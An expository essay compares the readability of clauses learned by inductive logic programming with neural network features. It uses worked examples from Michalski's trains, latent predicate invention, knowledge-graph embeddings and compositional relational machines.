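# Logical clauses and neural features: which learned representations are easier to read

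## Clauses, neural features and what counts as readable

A neural network stores what it learns as numbers, the weights on the connections between many simple computing units. Systems in inductive logic programming (ILP), a field the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton founded in 1991, store what they learn as logical rules. An ILP system starts from positive and negative examples and from background knowledge, the relations and definitions its users give it. It then searches for rules that, together with the background knowledge, imply as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible.

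Researchers in inductive logic programming have long held that people can read the programs it learns. In *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, Cropper and Dumančić (2020) state without qualification that logic programs "can be easily read by humans", whereas a neural learner produces a table of numbers. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what we mean by reading. The difficulty is easiest to see in a very small problem written out both ways.

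### Ten trains

In the 1970s Ryszard Michalski, an early researcher in the machine learning of rules, drew ten goods trains, five eastbound and five westbound. The task is to work out from the cars and their loads what separates the two groups. *INDUCE Trains Data set* (Michalski and Stepp, 1994) lists the rules that Michalski and J. B. Larson published in 1977. The simplest is that a train with a short, closed-top car goes east.

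In an open letter of July 1994, which survives in an email from Srinivasan (1994), the British AI pioneer Donald Michie recalled that he had published the diagram in the computer press more than ten years earlier and that readers had mailed him their own theories. Theory A was again the rule about the short closed car. Under Theory B, a train went west if it had two cars or a car with a corrugated roof. Under Theory C, it went east if it carried more than two kinds of load. Under Theory D, it went west if the total number of sides of all its loads, counting a circle as one side, was a divisor of 60.

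In ILP notation a rule of this sort is a clause, a statement of the form "head if body" in which the body is a list of conditions that must all hold. Here is a clause about short cars, followed by a stricter one that also mentions the roof:

p(X) ← has_car(X,Y), short(Y)

p(X) ← has_car(X,Y), short(Y), closed(Y)

The arrow means "if" and the commas mean "and". X stands for any train and Y for some car. Words such as *short* and *has_car* are predicates, which name properties or relations. So the stricter clause means that a train has property p if it has a car that is short and closed. The background knowledge contains facts about particular trains, for example that train t1 has a car c1_1, which is long and closed.

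Srinivasan, Baskar and colleagues (2022), in *Composition of Relational Features with an Application to Explaining Black-Box Predictors*, treat each such clause C as a yes-or-no function of an object, which they call a relational feature. Write B for the background knowledge. To find the value for an object a, put a in place of X and see whether p(a) follows:

f(a) = 1 if B and C together imply p(a); otherwise f(a) = 0.

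They give the values for two trains, t1 (eastbound) and t2 (westbound), under four clauses.

| Body of the clause | In words | t1 | t2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| has_car(X,Y), short(Y) | some car is short | 1 | 1 |
| has_car(X,Y), closed(Y) | some car is closed | 1 | 1 |
| has_car(X,Y), short(Y), closed(Y) | one and the same car is short and closed | 1 | 0 |
| has_car(X,Y), has_car(X,Z), short(Y), closed(Z) | some car is short and some car, perhaps a different one, is closed | 1 | 1 |

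Train t1 has a short closed car. Substituting that car for Y satisfies every condition, so t1 gets a 1 on every clause. Train t2 has a short car, which satisfies the clause about short cars, and a closed car, but no car that is both. No choice of Y satisfies the clause about short closed cars, so its value for t2 is 0, and the condition on the roof separates the two trains.

Now take the same trains to an ordinary neural network. Someone must first flatten each train into a row of fixed length, and Michalski and Stepp supply such a version: 32 entries per train, covering the number of cars and of kinds of load, five attributes for each car position, and ten yes-or-no entries for which loads stand next to each other. A hidden unit, meaning a unit that sits between the input and the output, takes a weighted sum of its inputs x, adds a constant b and passes the result through a simple function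 g:

h = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

An invented unit with only four inputs will do for illustration. Let s₁ and c₁ be 1 if the first car behind the engine is short and closed respectively, let s₂ and c₂ do the same for the next car, and suppose that training has produced

h = max(0, 0.9s₁ + 0.7c₁ − 0.4s₂ + 0.6c₂ − 0.5).

For a train with a long closed car followed by a short closed one, h is 0.7 − 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.4. For a train with a short open car followed by a long closed one, h is 0.9 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.0. The unit is active for both trains, and more active for the second, which has no short closed car. These values don't make clear which property of trains the unit responds to.

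The arithmetic is fully visible, but the formula doesn't come with a shorter statement of when the unit becomes active. A person could work one out by trying all sixteen combinations of inputs. A unit can also compute a simple condition. For example, max(0, s₁ + c₁ − 1) equals 1 exactly when the first car is short and closed. But training adjusts weights to reduce prediction errors without attaching a definition to any unit, and in a deep network most units take their inputs from other unnamed units.

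King (2026) observes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that a neural network may spread one concept over many parameters, while "a single parameter may contribute to many different concepts", which makes the network harder to read. The same is true of units. In a distributed representation, each property is spread over many units and each unit helps represent many properties. Researchers do use tools such as sparse autoencoders to find neural features, which are units or directions in a network's activations that respond to a recognisable property. But they have to find and describe these features after training, and a description can be wrong.

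The ILP researchers Dumančić and Blockeel (2017) go further in *Demystifying Relational Latent Representations*, writing that the features in embeddings "have no inherent meaning". Embeddings replace people, places and other entities with lists of numbers chosen so that true facts score high and false ones low. Their claim seems too strong, because a feature may well have a meaning that nobody has written down. King points to protein models that, trained only on amino-acid sequences, come to represent the structure and function of proteins.

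Lambda terms are another symbolic alternative to neural features. A lambda term is a program built only from variables, function definitions and function applications, usually with some given primitives. The rule about short closed cars might become λt. some (λc. and (short c) (closed c)) (cars t), which is as exact as the clause but much harder to read.

### The argument for clauses

The case for clauses over neural features seldom appears in one piece. Put together from several papers, it runs roughly as follows:

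Premise 1: Every predicate in a learned clause has a meaning that people fixed in advance, in the background knowledge.

The second premise is that a clause has exact truth conditions. For any object, the clause and the background knowledge determine whether the value is 1 or 0.

Premise 3: A complex clause decomposes into simpler clauses, each with exact truth conditions of its own.

Conclusion: People can understand and check the intermediate steps of what the system has learned.

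Srinivasan and colleagues come closest to giving the full argument. They build a network with a clause at every node to remedy the opacity of neural networks' internal representations, and cautiously conclude that the clauses are "potentially intelligible to a person familiar with the meanings of these relations". Dumančić, Guns and colleagues (2019) write more bluntly in *Learning Relational Representations with Auto-encoding Logic Programs* that logic is "easy to understand and interpret", while deep learning is a black box. Cropper and Dumančić attribute logic's readability to its similarity to natural language. In *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) infer directly from the symbolic form of learned hypotheses that humans can inspect them.

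This is an argument rather than a finding. Dumančić and colleagues' experiments measured whether the new representation helped another learning program, and they involved no human readers. In a footnote, however, Cropper and Dumančić refer to a study with human participants.

The premises hold fairly well, at least for the trains. Clauses can be decomposed, for example, because adding a condition to one can turn a 1 into a 0 but never a 0 into a 1. A reader can therefore find out why t2 fails the test for a short closed car by checking whether it has a short car (yes), a closed car (yes), and a car that is both (no). Hidden units can't be checked this way, because removing a term from a weighted sum leaves another weighted sum that is no easier to interpret.

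The argument draws a conclusion about people from premises about logic. People who write papers on ILP read clauses fluently, so they can easily overlook this gap. But the same argument would also show that lambda terms are readable, because their primitives have fixed meanings, they return exact results, and they decompose into smaller terms. Srinivasan and colleagues grant that the intermediate representations in DreamCoder, a system that learns programs in lambda notation, have "clearly defined interpretations". A few lines later, they object that lambda expressions can prove "daunting" as a language for interpreting the results. That objection makes sense only if a clear meaning is not enough to make a representation readable. Any advantage that clauses have over lambda terms must come from something else, perhaps the notation or the familiarity of the names.

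### Where it may fail

Familiarity is the most obvious weak point, and even ordinary words can mislead. One of the rules that Michalski and Larson published classifies a train as westbound if it has three cars or a car with a jagged top. This is evidently the same rule as Theory B, which has two cars instead of three. The numbers differ because the data set counts the engine as a car and Michie's reader did not. A newcomer who applied the published rule with the everyday meaning of "car" would look for trains of the wrong length and have no reason to suspect the mistake. People fixed the definition in the background knowledge in advance, but that definition does not always match what the name suggests.

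Specialist vocabulary makes learned representations even harder to read. Cropper and Dumančić illustrate the readability of ILP with a rule from drug design. Drug A is better than drug B if B has no substitutions at positions 4 and 5 and a flexibility above 6 at position 3, while at position 3 A has a polarisability of 1, a hydrogen-donor value of 0 and less flexibility than B. A medicinal chemist may find this informative, but other readers can follow little more than the grammar. To show that their learned features were interpretable, Dumančić and Blockeel explained the ones from film and university data but left out those from chemical and medical data, because interpreting them takes extensive knowledge.

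The machine may also introduce names that nobody knows. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues call a predicate name public if it is already part of the background knowledge of every reader in a given population, and private otherwise. They give a small program in which p(X,Y) holds if p1(X,Z) and p1(Z,Y) hold, and p1(X,Y) holds if X is the father or mother of Y. If John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, then p(john,harry) holds, because p is the grandparent relation. Most people will need a moment to see this, but they would not if p and p1 were named *grandparent* and *parent*, even though the logic would be identical.

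Clauses can also grow long, and most rule learners are built on the assumption that shorter rules are easier to understand. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) quotes Pazzani's complaint from 2000 that there had been "no study that shows that people find smaller models more comprehensible", and adds that more recent evidence casts doubt on whether experts prefer short rules at all. The work of applying a rule also matters, since Theory D fits on one line but is tedious to apply to even a single train. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes Michie's "human window" as the class of programs with the right balance between storage and computation for human understanding. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai (2020) found that people who received a learned theory outside a window of this kind did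 worse at a simple game than people who had no help.

Finally, readers may misunderstand a text that looks clear. In the last two rows of the table above, the clause for a short closed car and the clause for a short car plus a closed car use the same predicates but differ in whether *short* and *closed* share a variable. Anyone who overlooks the variables will misclassify t2. Srinivasan and colleagues twice print the clause for a short closed car with short(X) and closed(X) in place of short(Y) and closed(Y), which describes the train as short and closed and gives the car no properties. Hardly anyone will be confused, because the predicate names make the intention obvious, but a reader who corrects the slip without noticing it is relying on those names rather than reading the logic.

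The conventions of logic programming also cause errors. ILP usually follows the closed-world assumption, which treats anything that the background knowledge does not make true as false. In everyday reasoning, people more often treat a fact that nobody has mentioned as unknown.

### Five senses of "readable"

Much of the disagreement about clauses and neural features comes from using one word for several achievements. It helps to separate five of them.

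A person can parse a representation if they can tell what each part contributes, for example that Y is the same car in both conditions. Applying it is harder because the person must get new cases right. Muggleton and colleagues set out to measure this ability, which they called comprehensibility. The grandparent program shows that people may parse a rule and still need effort to apply it.

A person can name a representation if they can give it a short description that others understand, such as "has a short closed car". Researchers who study neural features mostly try to name them, because a unit has no text to parse. Names are easy to get wrong. Suppose a researcher had looked at the invented hidden unit only on the train with the short closed car, seen that it was active, and labelled it a detector of short closed cars. The label would be clear and memorable but wrong, as the unit's activation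 on the other train shows.

A rule can be short, clear and plausible but still false. Most people would bet on Theory A before Theory D, although both fitted the ten trains. Michie's letter reported that he had "meanwhile observed ten more trains", and that all four theories failed on the enlarged set of twenty. This was hardly an impartial test of human judgement, since the new trains came from a program by Muggleton and Michie assigned their directions himself by a secret rule. Plausibility is also a poor guide to usefulness. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) had language models grade explanations of learned programs. The machine-written explanations that earned the higher grades gave human learners no advantage over studying examples on their own.

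The last sense is truth about the model, meaning that the description matches what the system actually computes. Clauses have their most secure advantage here. When an ILP system classifies trains by a clause, the clause is the mechanism, whereas a description of a neural feature is always a separate hypothesis that needs testing. Clauses lose this advantage when researchers use them to explain another model's predictions, as Srinivasan and colleagues do. A clause can also describe the model correctly and still be wrong about the world. A system that had learned Theory A, for example, would have been entirely transparent but wrong about the enlarged set of trains.

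### Michie's three criteria

In 1988, Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning, which Muggleton and colleagues summarise. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also provides its hypotheses in symbolic form. The ultra-strong criterion further requires the system to teach its hypothesis to a person, who must then perform better than someone who has studied only the training data.

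Most modern machine learning, including neural networks, meets the weak criterion, and ILP systems meet the strong one. The strong criterion requires only symbols, so meeting it does not establish readability, though ILP researchers have often treated it as if it did. A lambda term satisfies the strong criterion, and so does the grandparent program with p and p1 for names. Only the ultra-strong criterion lets an experimenter test for readability and find it absent. Muggleton and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they knew of no documented attempt to apply the ultra-strong criterion to any learning system, even within ILP.

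The ultra-strong criterion is demanding, and in one respect odd. It compares people taught by the system with people who study the examples unaided, so the result depends on how hard the concept is to discover as well as on how easy the rule is to read. Michie's readers arrived at Theory A by looking at ten drawings. A system that taught them Theory A in perfectly clear English would have improved their performance little, and so would have failed the criterion even though anybody can read the rule. The criterion can detect a benefit only where people cannot easily find the rule themselves but can use it once they have it.

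Such a comparison doesn't require clauses, either. Ai and colleagues place no limit on the format of the machine's output, and earlier experiments in the same line of research used text and pictures as well as logic programs. In principle, a researcher could test a description of a neural feature in the same way.

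## Latent predicates learned from relational data

The clauses about trains use only predicates that people supplied. A learner limited to such predicates may need very long rules, or may be unable to express a regularity. The 2025 paper *Satisfiability Modulo Theory Meets Inductive Logic Programming* describes a learner that fails on all but the simplest of its network tasks until it is allowed to define a new predicate for a chain of two links. ILP researchers call defining new predicates in this way predicate invention. It makes the first premise of the argument for clauses harder to defend, because nobody fixed the meaning of an invented predicate in advance.

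Prediction accuracy usually guides predicate invention, but two systems from KU Leuven work without labels. Auto-encoding logic programs compress a set of facts, and CUR²LED sorts entities and their relationships into clusters. Both produce latent predicates, which at first have no human-given names.

### Compressing a family

An auto-encoder is normally a neural network that squeezes its input into a smaller code and then rebuilds the input from it. Dumančić and colleagues replaced both halves with logic programs. An encoder E maps a knowledge base KB, which is a set of facts, to latent facts, and a decoder D maps these back. Dumančić, Guns and colleagues (2018), in *Auto-encoding Logic Programs*, an extended abstract that preceded the full paper, give a complete example. It starts from four facts: mother(anna,dirk), female(anna), father(tom,dirk) and male(tom). The encoder is

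latent1(X,Y) ← mother(X,Y) ; father(X,Y)

latent2(X) ← female(X)

The semicolon means "or", so the first line abbreviates two clauses with the same head. From the four facts the encoder derives three latent ones: latent1(anna,dirk), latent1(tom,dirk) and latent2(anna). The decoder is

mother(X,Y) ← latent1(X,Y), latent2(X)

father(X,Y) ← latent1(X,Y), not latent2(X)

female(X) ← latent2(X)

male(X) ← not latent2(X)

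Most readers will see that latent1 means "parent of" and latent2 means "female". The learner's measure of error is the number of facts that go missing or appear wrongly:

loss = |D(E(KB)) Δ KB|

Δ denotes the symmetric difference, the facts that belong to one set but not both. The output printed in the abstract is identical to the input, which would make the loss 0. But applied strictly, the last clause classifies everyone not known to be female as male, including Dirk. The output then contains male(dirk), which was not among the four facts, so the loss is 1. The error is easy to miss because Dirk is a man's name.

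Without some limit, the learner could reach a loss of zero by copying every predicate under a new name. The 2018 version therefore required fewer latent facts than original ones, and the family passes with three against four. Dumančić and colleagues later found a cap on the total too restrictive and limited the average number of facts per latent predicate instead:

Σ wᵢecᵢ / Σ ecᵢ ≤ γG

In this formula, ecᵢ is 1 if the learner selects encoder clause i and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the number of latent facts that the clause produces, G is the average number of facts per original predicate, and γ is a compression setting that the user chooses. The family has four facts and four predicates, so G = 1, while its two latent predicates average 1.5 facts. These latent predicates would fail the newer test unless γ were at least 1.5, and the researchers set γ to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 in their experiments. In a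 similar example in the full paper, latent1 produces four facts and G is only 9/5. Such a predicate can be selected only alongside enough narrower ones to bring the average down. This works slightly against readability, since "parent" is useful to people because it covers more cases than "mother" or "father".

The learner builds its encoder and decoder programs by listing candidate clauses and selecting among them. It lists every encoder body up to a set length whose conditions share a variable, gives each body a new head, and builds decoder clauses from the latent predicates in the same way. It discards duplicates and any decoder clause with more than half of its conclusions wrong, which removes over half of the candidates. A constraint solver then looks for the selection with the lowest loss that satisfies the bottleneck and a few other constraints, such as having at least one decoder clause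 for every original predicate. Exact search is feasible only for tiny problems. For larger ones, the solver repeatedly fixes part of the best solution so far and searches over the rest.

The learner makes three candidates from the body p(X,Y), p(Y,Z), with heads h1(X,Y), h2(X,Z) and h3(Y,Z). If p means "parent of", h2 is the grandparent relation. h1 relates a parent to a child who has children, and h3 relates a parent to a child when the parent's own parent is recorded. Neither h1 nor h3 has an everyday name, and nothing in the loss favours h2 over them.

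### What the experiments measured

To test whether latent facts are useful, Dumančić and colleagues trained Markov logic networks, which attach weights to logical formulas, on the original data and on the latent data. They compared the areas under the precision-recall curve, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a model finds most of the true facts and predicts few false ones. Switching from the original to the latent data raised the score from 0.18 to 0.68 on Cora-ER, where the task is matching duplicate records of publications. The score rose by about 0.18 on both IMDB (films) and WebKB (university web pages), and by 0.09 on UWCSE (a university department).

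These results concern prediction. The researchers did not test their claim that logic is easy to understand, and their explanation of the Cora-ER result gives some reason to doubt it. They limited all formulas to length three. Recognising a duplicate means combining a similar title, the same authors and the same venue, which they say three of the original predicates cannot express. A latent predicate combines several original conditions, so the latent model could express the pattern within the limit. At least part of the gain therefore came from formulas that are short when written with latent predicates but would be longer with the original ones.

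The latent facts do not preserve all of the original data. On Cora-ER, the encodings with the worst reconstruction gave the best predictions. Dumančić and colleagues suggest that the lost facts were noise or irrelevant to the task. That may well be right, but a person reading the latent facts could not tell what was missing.

### Clusters without a definition

*Clustering-Based Relational Unsupervised Representation Learning with an Explicit Distributed Representation* (Dumančić and Blockeel, 2016) introduced CUR²LED, a system whose latent predicates come from clustering and, unlike latent1, have no defining clause. CUR²LED describes each entity by a neighbourhood tree, which contains the entity, the things it is related to and their attributes, out to a fixed depth. It compares two trees in five respects: the entities' own attributes, their neighbours' attributes, how the entities connect,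 which particular neighbours they have, and which kinds of relation occur. The user weights these five similarities, and each set of weights gives a different clustering. For example, clustering the people in a university by their own attributes separates professors from students, while clustering them by their neighbours produces research groups.

Every cluster becomes a predicate, say cluster_1, that is true of the cluster's members. The system knows who belongs but has no written condition for belonging. In their later paper, Dumančić and Blockeel tried to recover one. For each member's tree they calculated the relative frequency of every element, such as a type of relation or an attribute value, and then kept the elements whose frequency varied little across the cluster. An element with mean frequency μ and standard deviation σ is θ-confident if

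0 ≤ σ ≤ θμ.

In the example, the relation advisedBy has frequencies of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 in the trees of a cluster's three members. The mean is 0.55 and the deviation 0.15. With θ = 0.3, the limit on the deviation is 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165, so advisedBy is included in the description, as is teaches. The relation member has a mean of only 0.11 and varies too much, so it is left out. Anyone who knows universities will guess that the cluster's members are professors, but the description doesn't include that label.

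The standard deviation in this example is 0.15 (more exactly, 0.157) only if we divide the sum of squared differences by three, the number of members. Dividing by two, as statisticians usually do for a sample, gives 0.19, which removes advisedBy from the description. The choice of divisor would hardly matter in a large cluster. I worry more that, for clusters of any size, the method doesn't check whether non-members have the same frequencies, so a description may fit many entities that the predicate excludes. A θ-confident description therefore has much the same standing as a label on a neural feature.

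Dumančić and Blockeel concede that these descriptions are less readable because they depart from ordinary logical syntax, but still consider them far more transparent than embeddings. This seems fair, since the user at least chose the kinds of similarity used to form the clusters.

The two researchers gave the latent features to TILDE, a program that learns decision trees with logical conditions at the nodes. On IMDB, a single feature separated actors from directors. The people in it had links to films and had worked under another person. On UWCSE, one feature replaced a three-node tree. It picked out people who either held a faculty position or had links to people at a certain stage of a study programme, an indirect but recognisable description of a professor.

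However, both tasks are easy, and TILDE had already solved them almost perfectly with the original predicates. The latent features made much more difference on Mutagenesis, where the task is to predict which chemical compounds cause mutations. There they cut the tree from 27 nodes to 3 and raised accuracy by 4 per cent. On Hepatitis, where the task is to predict the type of a patient's infection, they cut the tree from 22 nodes to 5 and raised accuracy by 11 per cent. Dumančić and Blockeel did not interpret either of these smaller trees, so their demonstration that latent features can be readable rests on the two tasks where the features were least needed.

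### Where the length goes

A tree with three nodes sounds easier to read than one with 27. But the three nodes test latent predicates, and the reader has to learn what those mean. The 2016 paper gives the size of the vocabulary as well as the size of the trees, with ranges over the different clustering settings:

| Data set | Nodes, original data | Nodes, latent data | Predicates, original data | Predicates, latent data |
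|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2.0 | 1.0 | 5 | 55–75 |
| UWCSE | 3.0 | 1.0–4.4 | 10 | 68–109 |
| Mutagenesis | 27.2 | 1.8–11.0 | 12 | 17–53 |
| Hepatitis | 22.4 | 5.3–29.3 | 22 | 28–85 |
| WebKB | 18.2 | 10.0–32.2 | 775 | 55–65 |

On UWCSE, CUR²LED invented at least 68 predicates, and TILDE then needed only one of them. WebKB is an exception, because the vocabulary shrank there. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to CUR²LED, because a reader needs to understand only the predicates that appear in the tree, and Dumančić and Blockeel later found that they could discard 20 to 30 per cent of the features without harm. Still, the number of nodes doesn't measure how hard each one is to understand.

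When a new predicate shortens a clause, we can calculate how much detail has been left out. *Knowledge Refactoring for Inductive Program Synthesis* (Dumančić, Guns and Cropper, 2020) explains two standard operations on logic programs. Folding replaces conditions that match a clause's body with its head, and unfolding reverses this. In one example, a clause for building a Lego pillar has seven conditions, three of which stack bricks on top of each other. If a new predicate, ver, replaces those three, the pillar clause needs only five conditions. But ver has to be defined in a separate clause, so the whole program grows from eight items to ten, counting both heads and conditions. Each use of ver saves two items and its definition adds four, so the program becomes shorter only from the third use onwards. The paper's system, Knorf, searches for foldings that make the whole program smaller without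 changing its results. Its successor MaxRefactor, described in *Scalable Knowledge Refactoring using Constrained Optimisation* (2024), also aims at compression, and neither system optimises for human understanding.

Now unfold latent1. Suppose that a learner working on the latent family facts came up with this clause (an invented one):

q(X,W) ← latent1(X,Y), latent1(Y,Z), latent1(Z,W)

The clause for q has three conditions, each using latent1, which stands for either mother or father. Unfolding it therefore gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 clauses, from mother–mother–mother to father–father–father, with 24 conditions between them. In general, k uses of a latent predicate with m alternatives unfold into mᵏ clauses. A reader who has recognised latent1 as "parent" can see without unfolding that q is the great-grandparent relation, while other readers must keep going back to the definition. The logic is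 the same in both cases, as it was with the grandparent program.

With cluster_1 even this fails. It has no body to put back, and the only thing one could substitute is a list of members.

### Embeddings for comparison

A definition that takes effort to read is still more than an embedding provides. Dumančić, García-Durán and Niepert (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Distributional and Symbolic Paradigms for Relational Learning*, set logical learners against knowledge-graph embeddings. One embedding method, TransE, gives each relation a vector as well as each entity, and scores a possible fact r(h,t) by

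s(r,h,t) = −‖e_h + e_r − e_t‖,

so that adding the relation's vector to the first entity's should land close to the second's. Take some invented two-dimensional vectors: (1,0) for Anna, (2,0) for Tom, (1,1) for Dirk and (0,1) for the relation *mother*. Then mother(anna,dirk) scores 0, the highest possible value, and mother(tom,dirk) scores −1. The ranking is right, but neither coordinate means "female" or "parent". Another method, DistMult, multiplies the three vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Since the order of multiplication makes no difference, mother(anna,dirk) and mother(dirk,anna) always get the same score.

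Neither approach was better overall. With decision trees and support vector machines as classifiers, embeddings did better on Hepatitis and Carcinogenesis, logical learners did better on three other data sets, and they tied on two. Embeddings were clearly better at filling in missing facts. On FB15k-237, a standard collection of general facts, TILDE ranked the right answer in its top ten 28 per cent of the time, against 42 to 50 per cent for the neural methods. On WN18-RR, a collection of relations between words, the rate was 16 per cent for TILDE and 49 to 52 per cent for the neural methods.

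TILDE had looked better in the first version of the paper. The evaluation put the correct answer first whenever several answers tied, and TILDE produced a great many ties. Some of them came from clauses of this form:

relationA(X,Y) ← relationB(X,Z), relationC(Z,W)

Because Y appears nowhere in the clause's body, the clause concludes that relationA holds between X and everything in the database whenever the conditions hold for X. Anyone who knows the notation can see this fault, and the researchers could filter out such clauses by their form alone. This is an advantage of clauses, since it is hard to see how one would spot the equivalent fault in a list of numbers.

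Clauses needn't mention particular entities, so they apply to new ones immediately, as *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) also notes, whereas the embeddings in the comparison need retraining. However, searching for rules on large graphs takes a lot of computation. The comparison's statement that logical methods "inherit interpretability from first-order logic" is an assumption. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) more cautiously describes learned rules as "expected to be humanly interpretable".

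### Asking a language model for names

Researchers have begun to use language models to replace private names in both logical clauses and lambda-calculus programs. In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) gave seven models small logic programs with some or all of the names removed. Each model suggested names three times and then chose from its suggestions. Four models then scored each name 1 if it was precise, 0.5 if correct but too general, and 0 if wrong. Fourteen people scored most of the same names.

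The better models did well on familiar material. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Command R+ correctly named every predicate in a program about family relations. The judging was less reliable. For a predicate meaning that one number is a divisor of another, the model judges preferred "divisible", which reverses the relation. The human judges got this right, but eight of the fourteen gave some credit to "ancestor" where the correct answer was "parent". Half marks are defensible, since every parent is an ancestor, but four of the eight gave full marks.

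Gentili and colleagues also tried a predicate that the ILP system Popper had actually invented. It holds between two places if a road or a one-way street leads directly from the first to the second. The names "direct connection", "directly connected" and "is connected" tied for first. I would not have accepted "is connected", because it suggests a link that works in both directions and perhaps over several steps. The same program has a separate predicate, *reachable*, for journeys of several steps.

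Gentili and colleagues masked the names of 24 predicates in the definitions of chemical structures in Mutagenesis, the dataset where Dumančić and Blockeel had stopped eight years earlier. GPT-4o and o3-mini produced names, but the researchers found it hard to tell whether they were meaningful. They left Mutagenesis out of the human evaluation because judging it takes an expert. The test was unusually hard because nearly all the names were masked, and those models are far behind today's, so a current model might well do better. Someone who knows chemistry would still have to check its names. The judges in the human evaluation only rated names, whereas participants in Muggleton and colleagues' experiment on invented predicates had to use the programs to classify examples.

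In *ADVENT*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models invent predicates and their names together. A model proposes a definition from examples, the logic programming language Prolog runs it on positive and negative cases, and the model revises it using the results. The tests used poker hands disguised as Michalski's trains, with cards as cars, suits as shapes and ranks as load numbers, so that the models couldn't rely on the rules of poker. Aleph, an ILP system that doesn't invent predicates, learned none of the nine types of hand when it could not refer to cards by position. With predicates from a language model, it succeeded in 58 per cent of trials on average across seven models. Adding the Prolog check raised this to 80 per cent, while having the models criticise their own proposals instead raised it to 73 per cent.

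The learned rules are very short. A straight, for example, is defined by the single condition has_consecutive_ranks, with a second clause for the ace. That condition unfolds into sixteen, including searches for the lowest and highest cards and a check for duplicates, but its name is clear enough that few readers need to look at them. Yu and colleagues call one such composed rule "immediately comprehensible", though they did not test it on anyone. The models had worked with shapes and loads, and Yu and colleagues translated the predicates back into poker terms for publication to make them readable.

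Prolog can check a definition but not a name, because a program gives the same results whatever its predicates are called. King draws a further limit: formal verification can show that a new predicate is consistent with stated premises, but not that it matches a real regularity in nature. King accordingly regards predicate invention by language models as a research programme rather than a finished result. One of the rules that Yu and colleagues print illustrates the difficulty:

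one_pair(A) ← has_duplicate_rank(A)

Both names are clear, but the rule does not correctly define one pair in poker, because three of a kind and a full house also contain duplicate ranks. The rule passed because the negative examples for each type of hand came only from lower-ranked hands, and the only hands below one pair have no duplicate ranks. A poker player would probably notice the mistake on reading the rule.

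## A neural network with a clause at every node

When a system invents latent predicates, people have to work out what they mean. Srinivasan and colleagues avoided this by fixing the meaning of every intermediate step before training. Their compositional relational machine (CRM) is a neural network with a clause at each node, and the clauses use only predicates from the background knowledge. They use it mainly to explain the predictions of other networks, whose predictions come without explanations. They describe ILP's models as human-readable, which they say is "often one step closer to being human-understandable", but their experiments do not test human understanding.

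### Clauses at the input only

The CRM has a simpler predecessor, the deep relational machine (DRM), which Lodhi proposed in 2013. A DRM is an ordinary deep network whose inputs are the values of relational features. For a molecule, one input might be 1 if the molecule has a seven-membered ring connected to a lactone ring, and 0 otherwise. The hidden layers weight and add these values in the usual way. So we know what every input means, but the hidden units are as hard to interpret as those in any other network.

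Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2019), in *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information*, explained a DRM's predictions post hoc, which means that they built a second, logical model to account for what the network had already predicted. Suppose that a DRM classifies a train as eastbound. The method lists the features that have the value 1 for this train and collects other trains with similar features, its neighbourhood. It then looks for the combination of listed features that, as the body of a clause, best reproduces the DRM's answers in the neighbourhood. The score is the local fidelity:

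fidelity = (|A⁺| + |A⁻|) / (|E⁺| + |E⁻|)

E⁺ contains the neighbours that the DRM puts in the same class as the train, and E⁻ contains the rest. A⁺ is the part of E⁺ that the clause accepts, and A⁻ is the part of E⁻ that it rejects. For example, if the DRM classifies six of ten neighbours as eastbound, and the clause accepts five of those six and rejects three of the other four, the fidelity is (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8. The calculation doesn't use the trains' actual directions.

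Neighbourhoods are small, so several clauses often tie for the highest fidelity. Srinivasan, Vig and Bain break the ties with an expert's ranking of the predicates by relevance, because "readability alone may not be enough". They quote R. D. King, the domain expert on an earlier project, who complained that hypotheses "mix apples and oranges together". Suppose an explanation has four conditions: some car is short, some car is closed, some car has three wheels, and some car has a triangular load. If the expert considers length and roof more relevant than wheels and loads, the method favours grouping short with closed and wheels with load over grouping closed with wheels and short with load. Both programs unfold to the same clause and have the same fidelity. This is a sensible use of expertise, but the expert is ranking the vocabulary, which is a different task from reading the explanations.

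The same paper contains a revealing slip. To introduce their notation, the three researchers take the rule about short closed cars and define two features, F1 for "some car is short" and F2 for "some car is closed". They then rewrite the rule as

Class(x,East) ← F1(x), F2(x)

But this rule is weaker, and the westbound train t2 satisfies it. Each feature describes the whole train, so its value, 1 or 0, doesn't show which car made it true. For the same reason, a DRM's hidden units can't recover the stronger rule from F1 and F2 alone. They need an input for short closed cars.

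### Building clauses from simple ones

Srinivasan and colleagues found a way of combining clauses that keeps track of the cars. It starts from what they call simple clauses. Some conditions in the body of a clause depend on others. For example, short(Y) depends on has_car(X,Y), which introduces Y. An end condition is one that no other condition depends on, and a simple clause has exactly one. The clause with the body has_car(X,Y), short(Y) is simple, but the clause for a short closed car is not, because short(Y) and closed(Y) are both end conditions.

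Simple clauses can still be long. For example, if the background knowledge had predicates for loads and their shapes, then has_car(X,Y), has_load(Y,Z), triangle(Z) would form a chain that ends in a single condition.

Two operators build everything else. The operator ρ2 joins the bodies of two clauses, after renaming variables so that the bodies share only the object X. The operator ρ1 takes one clause and equates two of its variables, provided that they stand for the same type of thing, so a car can equal a car but not a load. Here is the derivation for short closed cars:

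C₁: p(X) ← has_car(X,Y), short(Y)

C₂: p(X) ← has_car(X,Z), closed(Z)

Joined by ρ2: p(X) ← has_car(X,Y), short(Y), has_car(X,Z), closed(Z)

Equated by ρ1: p(X) ← has_car(X,Y), short(Y), has_car(X,Z), closed(Z), Y = Z

The joined clause is true of t2, but the equated clause is false of it because Y and Z must be the same car. This also makes one of the two has_car conditions redundant.

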